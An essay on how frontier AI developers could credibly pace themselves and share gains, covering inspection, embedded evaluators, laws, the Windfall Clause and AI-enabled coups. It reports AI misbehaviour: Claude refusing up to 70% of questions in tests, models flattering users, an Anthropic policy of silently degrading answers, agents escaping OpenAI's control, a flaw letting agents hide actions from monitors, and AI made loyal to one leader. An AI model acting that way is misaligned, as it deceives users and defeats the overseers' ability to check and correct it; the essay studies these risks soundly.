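Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. OpenAI wants shared standards that do not penalise the more cautious company. An agreement with these aims would be easier to reach, but it would also come close to a promise that today's leaders will stay ahead.

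How far that happens depends on the form of the slowdown. Take again a leader whose capability doubles every year and a follower six months, or 26 weeks, behind. After one year the position would be as follows:

| Arrangement | Follower's capability as a share of the leader's | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 71% | 26 weeks |
| Both slow so that capability doubles every two years | 71% | 52 weeks |
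| Only the leader delays, by six weeks | 77% | 20 weeks |
| Only the follower delays, by six weeks | 65% | 32 weeks |
| Both accept a ceiling at the leader's starting level | 100% | Level |

Equal slowing preserves the ratio between leader and follower and doubles the time the follower needs to catch up. The follower may come to resent this freeze, as Japan resented its naval ratio. But it compares well with a race in which automated research speeds up the leader and cuts the follower's share to one-eighth, as in the earlier example. Slowing everyone before that happens would prevent power from becoming much more concentrated, though it would not spread power more widely.

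A ceiling helps followers more than equal slowing does, because the leader has to wait for them. Anthropic's release clause also helps followers, since any delay it requires uses up Anthropic's lead. So a leader will probably prefer equal slowing and a follower will probably prefer a ceiling, and they may agree on pacing and then disagree about what to measure.

A ceiling on one measure would still leave the leader with more customers and more chips. The leader's advantage would also depend on how developers lift the ceiling. A leader that invents the monitoring method needed for the next level could keep it secret and advance alone, unless it had to share the method with its followers.

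## Checking whether a developer keeps its promises

A developer can announce restraint without meaning it, and even patient rivals will cheat if they can hide it for long enough. So a promise that nobody can check gives rivals no reason to hold back, and an honest developer loses time without being able to prove its restraint.

Inspection helps only if it would probably catch a cheat. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 50% likely to be keeping a promise. An inspector would find a breach with probability c and would never accuse an honest company. If the inspector finds nothing, the chance that the rival is honest becomes

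0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − c)] = 1/(2 − c).

Suppose one developer is 50% sure that another is keeping its promise, and an inspector then finds no breach. If the inspector could never find a breach, the figure stays at 50%. It rises to 67% if the inspector would find half of all breaches, and to 91% if the inspector would find nine in ten. In the earlier example with a 9% chance of a decisive lead, each developer had to be about 75% sure of the other, which would take an inspector who finds at least two in three breaches.

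Nobody has measured c for AI companies. It should be higher when an inspector can see more without asking the company's permission, and most existing methods are weak by that standard.

### Reports that companies write about themselves

In its second risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The gap suggests that a company can be wrong even when it sincerely says its safeguards are working.

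In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but now finds them valuable, because the company reveals alarming things that it did not have to. But his approval assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst, which readers cannot check.

Outside reviewers can partly check whether a developer keeps its promises. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR (2026) then told the public about both the redactions and the argument. In a May review of a different report, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its staff's use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size,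 the coarseness of its questions and their framing.

That section matters for concentrated power as well as safety, because automated research is the most likely way for a small lead to become decisive. Unfortunately, the evidence there was weak.

### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI used Anthropic's public interface, and both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

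The results showed weaknesses in both companies' models. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but they were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules. In tests designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter.

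A competitor makes a good tester because it has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. It may also exaggerate them, and the company that owns the model can end the testing at any time. That same August, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its terms of service, although it said safety testing could continue.

Neither company learned from the exercise what the other was training. Both tested models that any customer could already use, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether either company had a hidden lead. A developer could have passed every test while breaking a promise to slow down.

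### Sharing incidents through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum, which did not include xAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models.

Sharing reports among member companies is useful when they face the same problem. One company's report of a new attack, for example, can help another block it. Sharing is less useful as a check on promises, because each company decides what to report and the details normally stay among the members. News of a worrying capability might warn rivals that one of them is pulling ahead, but nobody outside the group would learn of it.

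### Outside auditors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing, never based on the result, and reviews their drafts only for confidential or risky material.

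Such a review still gives the company considerable control. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR could use the finished model and read its raw reasoning, but relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire for much else.

A better design is to put several companies through the same process. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger that AI agents inside a company might operate without its control. METR says it had more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in its previous work. If companies made a mutual promise, the same people could check every party without any company having to see a rival's secrets.

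### Evaluators inside the building

In September, Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, and can request cuts only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. No other evaluator has this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that does narrow biosafety reviews, still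 needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They differ a great deal, as the terms collected by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models might covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently |
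| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards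 for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz thinks all four assessors are good choices and their work is worthwhile. But he points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the job that matters most here. Suppose an inspector can examine only the areas where a third of possible breaches would occur, and would find 90% of the breaches there. It would have a 30% chance of finding a given breach, and a clean report would raise a rival's confidence that the developer is keeping its promises from 50% to only about 59%.

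#### What the companies held back, and why

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand that a finding be cut merely because it is unfavourable.

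Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that AI companies also fear evaluators will carry their secrets to a competitor. This fear is reasonable, since an organisation that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

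The pilot that Soni and Mehraj describe shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of such caution. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the cuts. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

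Outside researchers also need time to use the access they get. After the Hugging Face attack, three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, makes a similar objection to the METR team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

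#### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It gets its money from other sources, and in August it announced funding commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory they do other significant business with. Goodfire raises a similar question, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

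Refusing payment does not entirely remove the problem, because even a non-profit evaluator needs access and may hesitate to offend a company that can withdraw it. METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's case in May and received its best access yet in October, which is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. But this is only one case, and Anthropic may be unusually tolerant of criticism.

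The evaluators could reveal something about concentrated power if they were asked to examine more. METR has proposed measuring how much AI speeds up research inside a developer, which would help show whether that developer's lead was about to grow. At OpenAI, Apollo looks for models that work against their developer's intentions, so it will probably miss a model that OpenAI's leaders have deliberately made loyal to themselves.

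### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the five frontier developers and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is two pages long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company training and deploying frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, especially where they might help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and stops them from hacking other systems.
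- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

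The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and none sets a penalty.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The test requires that somebody can see what the company does, that a competent body can make the company justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. The accord could meet the first two requirements inside each company, but the company's own board would be the judge. Rivals learn nothing from a report that goes only to OpenAI's directors, so the accord does little to support mutual restraint.

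The accord may also have lowered expectations. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That may well be true, because the accord commits OpenAI to much less than the access Altman promised in September.

The four layers concern safety and barely address concentrated power. A company whose models worked as intended would comply even if it planned to dominate everyone else. The board committee might restrain an executive who misused the models, but only if its members were willing to oppose him.

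### How companies kept their earlier promises

Researchers have already scored companies on two older sets of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and research into AI's risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

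A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it told nobody what it did. The distinction matters particularly for security, where a company has good reasons to keep some details private. The study is therefore a better measure of how checkable the promises were than of how many companies broke them.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from the first group, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They said they would define intolerable levels of risk, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted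 the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%.

These scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether developers followed them. The standard is also demanding, since older industries took decades to develop their methods. But a vague framework makes a breach hard to prove, so it is harder to hold a developer to a low-scoring framework. Neither study set out to measure a company's power or its lead over competitors.

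### What the law now requires

Several governments have turned parts of these promises into duties:

| Law | Main duties | Enforcement | What it reveals about power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and send the state summaries of risks from models used internally | Up to $1 million per violation | A little: officials may learn of strong unreleased models |
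| New York, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Who controls a developer, if the register records its owners |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Annual audits | An auditor's findings give officials something to act on | Nothing, if the audits cover only safety |
| European Union, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | The Commission can demand documents, test models and order a withdrawal; fines reach 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Somewhat more: which models use the most computing power and how widely businesses use them |

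California's law makes the biggest difference to voluntary promises, because once a developer writes a promise into its published framework, breaking it can be illegal. Misleading statements about whether the company complied can be illegal too. But the developer writes the framework and can leave out any promise it doesn't want to be bound by. The law also defines a catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and damage to property, so the definition would not cover a company gradually making a government dependent on it without hurting anybody.

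The penalties vary enormously. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of revenue, would earn enough to cover a $1 million penalty in about eight minutes. A penalty of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, which might change a decision to cheat. The European Commission can also inspect a model without an invitation from the developer, much as arms inspectors could visit missile sites at short notice. Reach is one of the grounds on which the Commission can give a model extra duties, and the law presumes reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use the model. That criterion comes closer to measuring power than anything in the American laws, although the extra duties are still mostly about safety.

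Older laws can also help. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He calls the company's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

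No court has yet ruled on any of this. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, which would be trivial unless the court counted a great many violations. It also wants an order changing how OpenAI operates, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Either of these could cost the company far more.

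## Duties to share profits and access

Inspectors might catch a developer that breaks a promise, but obliging the winner to give away much of the prize can also protect the promise by making winning less valuable. In the earlier two-developer example, winning everything was worth 20 per period, and restraint failed once a period of cheating had more than about a 9.4% chance of success. If the winner could keep only 10, that threshold would rise to almost 20%. Sharing some of the winnings with the losers would also give them less to fear, which would make a race safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

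### What giving does to the giver's power

In *The Gift* (1925), the French sociologist Marcel Mauss described three duties in societies from Polynesia to the Pacific coast of North America: to give, to accept gifts, and to give something in return. Someone who cannot reciprocate ends up with lower status than the giver.

The potlatch, a feast held by the Kwakwaka'wakw and their neighbours on that coast, shows how giving can make someone poorer and more important at once. The host gave his guests blankets, canoes and sheets of engraved copper, and sometimes destroyed property to prove that he could afford to. He might use up years of savings. But the guests recognised his rank by accepting, and a rival who could not match the gifts later lost standing. (The most extravagant contests took place after epidemics had left many titles vacant and traders had brought in cheap blankets, so they may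 not be typical.)

Marshall Sahlins, an American anthropologist, described a similar bargain in his 1963 essay on Melanesian "big men", who had no inherited office and could not simply give orders. A big man won followers by lending them pigs or helping with their marriage payments. In return they gave him work and food, which he gave away at feasts to outdo rivals elsewhere. Their debts gave him power, but he had to keep giving to hold on to it. If he took too much from them and gave back too little, they could desert or even kill him.

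A duty to share is therefore more likely to limit power if the giver cannot choose who benefits, or stop paying those who oppose him. (The Ju/'hoansi had their own protection against generous hunters, which was to insult the meat.)

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The company would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning them. The trigger is its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rate rises in steps, as with an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket:

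| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

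That would be a huge donation but would do little to deter racing. Cutting the prize by 10% in the two-developer example, from 20 to 18, raises the limit only from 9.4% to about 10.5%. A company with profits equal to half of world output would owe about 44% of them and still keep more than a quarter of world output. The brackets are preliminary, and steeper ones would deter more. But O'Keefe and colleagues also want signatories to stay competitive with companies that don't sign, which restricts how steep the brackets can be.

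The paper's legal argument depends on companies signing early. American courts generally let directors give away company money if the gift could plausibly benefit the company, and they judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. With a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, the paper estimates the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. This estimate discounts future payments at roughly 10% a year; at exactly 10%, it would be closer to $1 billion. The paper compares the clause to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been wildly excessive pay if anyone had known then what they would be worth.

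The low expected cost makes the clause easier to sign, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of a company's intentions. No frontier developer appears to have signed it.

#### Objections to the clause

The first problem is that profit is what remains after expenses, and a developer in a race may spend everything it earns on research and rented computing power. It could have revenue equal to 3% of world output and owe nothing while its power grew. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might exploit loopholes, and hope that careful drafting would close some of them. A trigger based on revenue or market value would probably be harder to avoid.

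Enforcement is more difficult. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a company that deliberately ignores it. Like a rising state's promise, the company's promise comes due when it is strongest. The company could hand over shares in advance instead of promising cash later, but *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that this would be practically impossible under English law if the company's constitution did not allow it and shareholders refused to amend the constitution.

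Sharing money is also different from sharing control. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits as one of several meanings people give to making AI more democratic. A developer could pay every dollar it owed and still decide alone what its models do. If only half of the prize of 20 were money, giving away half of the money would leave a prize of 15, and the limit on the chance of winning would rise to just 12.7%.

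Many people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, and the clause allows for one. But individual companies can agree to the clause without a political majority, and it could pay people in countries where those companies owe no tax.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a stricter commitment than the Windfall Clause. When it set up a company to raise money in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond the investors' caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

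In May 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would replace its cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares. He argued that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, and no longer did with many strong AI companies. But investors are unlikely to reach a cap in a crowded industry, so keeping it would cost them little. It would have mattered most if OpenAI came to dominate after all.

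OpenAI completed the change that October, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Fortune (2025) reported. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation also received a warrant that will give it significantly more shares if their price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

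An invented example shows what the Foundation gained and lost. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion, and that the non-profit received money only after they had reached those caps:

| Total paid to all owners | Non-profit's share with the cap | Non-profit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion (67%) | $780 billion |
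| $10 trillion | $9 trillion (90%) | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation does better with its stake if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI succeeds on a scale that would concentrate power. The warrant would make up some of that shortfall.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its holdings have almost certainly risen in value since, but its percentage stake in OpenAI has probably fallen because the company has sold new shares. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the Foundation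 bought none of those shares, that sale alone would have reduced a 26% stake to about 22.6%.

The Foundation has not given away much of this wealth yet. It gave about $41 million in 2025. It approved another $1 billion over eight months in 2026 and has paid out several hundred million of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It received its stake only late in 2025 and cannot spend shares until it sells them. It has said it will initially commit $25 billion, mainly to health and making AI safer.

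Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes a critic who asks whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Even if the Foundation is fully independent of Altman, its stake in OpenAI gains value as the company succeeds, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* points out. This helps if the aim is to share profits, but it also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want OpenAI to beat its competitors.

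### Public funds, taxes and gifts

In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, along with faster social support for workers and quicker expansion of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake, including people who own no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* dismisses the whole paper as marketing presented as policy.

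By July, Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. This is closer to a reciprocal obligation than a single company's gift would be, because his rivals would give up the same share. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over a decade, or about $410 a year for each American.

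Hill and Menke consider this inadequate, along with Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% tax on AI companies' shares. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investments now contribute more to the national budget than oil does.

Government ownership could also weaken government oversight. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. In Mauss's terms, the government would have accepted a gift and might feel it owed something in return.

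Government stakes in AI developers might bring little control. When asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" and pointed to the government's purchase of almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The purchase did not give the government a seat on Intel's board.

A tax avoids some of these problems, because the company cannot choose who benefits or decide to stop paying. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income. He also mentions giving everyone an investment account.

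In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares as a gift to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by another 50% above a baseline. If each rise compounds on the last, tenfold growth would allow five additions, which could take the fund to 15%. The initial 5% would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market debut.

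This at least makes the public's share grow with the company's success, although the board can refuse every increase. But Anthropic owns the fund outright and will choose the recipients, which could include "specific populations". The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which would be the most direct way to turn its giving into political influence. Even so, people who receive money from Anthropic might hesitate to oppose it.

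Individuals have made promises too. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the debut price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The same article quotes a historian of philanthropy as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by promising one SpaceX share to every child in America. That would cost about $10.7 billion, or $146 a child.

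### Sharing models and computing power

A share of developers' profits would not let outsiders build or study the most capable AI. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. Developers can distribute AI more broadly by publishing models, selling access to rivals, or helping outsiders obtain computing power.

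A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download, run and alter the model. This is the most dependable kind of access, because the developer cannot take the model back. But the developer can attach conditions or keep its next model private, and the best open models trail the best closed ones. Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open model from 2023, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's largest rivals, to ask for permission.

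Governments can force a company to license technology to competitors. In 1956 the US government settled an antitrust case against the Bell telephone company by requiring it to license thousands of existing patents free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found that this increased innovation by other companies, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell still controlled the market. Similarly, AI developers might need customers and chips as well as the leader's technology to challenge the leader.

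Chips are particularly hard to share because they are expensive and a few companies own most of them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons, supported by public money, philanthropy and companies, that would give independent scientists enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that the commons could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would push researchers towards ideas those developers overlook.

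### When developers cut off access

A supplier that can withdraw access at will can use that power against its rivals. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a company that makes programming software, with less than a week's notice. It did so because its rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through the next month.

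OpenAI similarly announced in August 2026 that it intended to end the programming tool Cursor's access to its models, after SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor. The proposed date of 12 November gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, far more than Windsurf had, but in both cases the supplier made the decision alone.

Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that let Claude silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Silently giving worse answers is in one respect worse than openly refusing, because customers who do not know about it cannot protest or switch to another supplier.

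Developers may also restrict access for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic had a good reason for this, but the partners with early access included Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

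Cutting off a rival can also cost the supplier money. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to Next Wave Wire, though either company can end the deal. SpaceX could hurt a competitor by ending it, but would lose $15 billion a year in revenue.

Developers could use the same power to enforce promises. They could agree in advance to deny models and computing power to anyone who broke a safety commitment, a punishment much like a merchants' embargo. They could also use their power to keep out newcomers, as many guilds did.

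### Does spreading capability check power?

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he does not want openness at any cost. But he objects that a few private companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions.

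The usual objection to publishing a powerful model is that it also helps people who want to do harm. Users can remove many safeguards by training the model further, and its developer cannot recall it. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 1.2% with twelve holders and 63% with a thousand. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that every holder is equally dangerous and leaves out what defenders could do with the same model, so it exaggerates the case for secrecy. But for some dangers, such as a new virus, defence may take much longer than attack.

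Open weights also do not reduce the gap in computing power, since a large developer might run a million copies of an open model while a university runs fifty. But they help people who want a second opinion from a model the leading company does not control, or who need software the company cannot switch off.

Access through a developer's own servers is easier to make safe because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off dangerous customers. But the developer could also cut off its opponents when they most need its models, which makes such access a poor check on the developer. Public rules on who qualifies, a minimum notice period before access ends and an outside body to hear appeals would make access more dependable while still allowing it to be withdrawn.

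A time limit could help with restricted releases like Project Glasswing. Defenders might get six months to repair their software before the developer had to offer the model more widely. That could work for fixable software flaws, but it would not work for instructions to make a biological virus, which would be just as dangerous six months later.

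## Limits on company leaders and on the governments they supply

The promises described so far are between companies. They do little to stop a chief executive from using his own company's AI systems to gain personal power, because he could do so while keeping every promise about training speed and model releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without oversight, members of the group could begin using it to consolidate power. This would require only a handful of people, whereas a traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot.

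### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation in three ways, and that company executives, heads of state and generals could all exploit them.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. If an army's drones and a ministry's software all take orders from one person, nobody in between can refuse an illegal order. The proposed safeguards are to make such systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, and to prevent any single official from controlling a large share of them.

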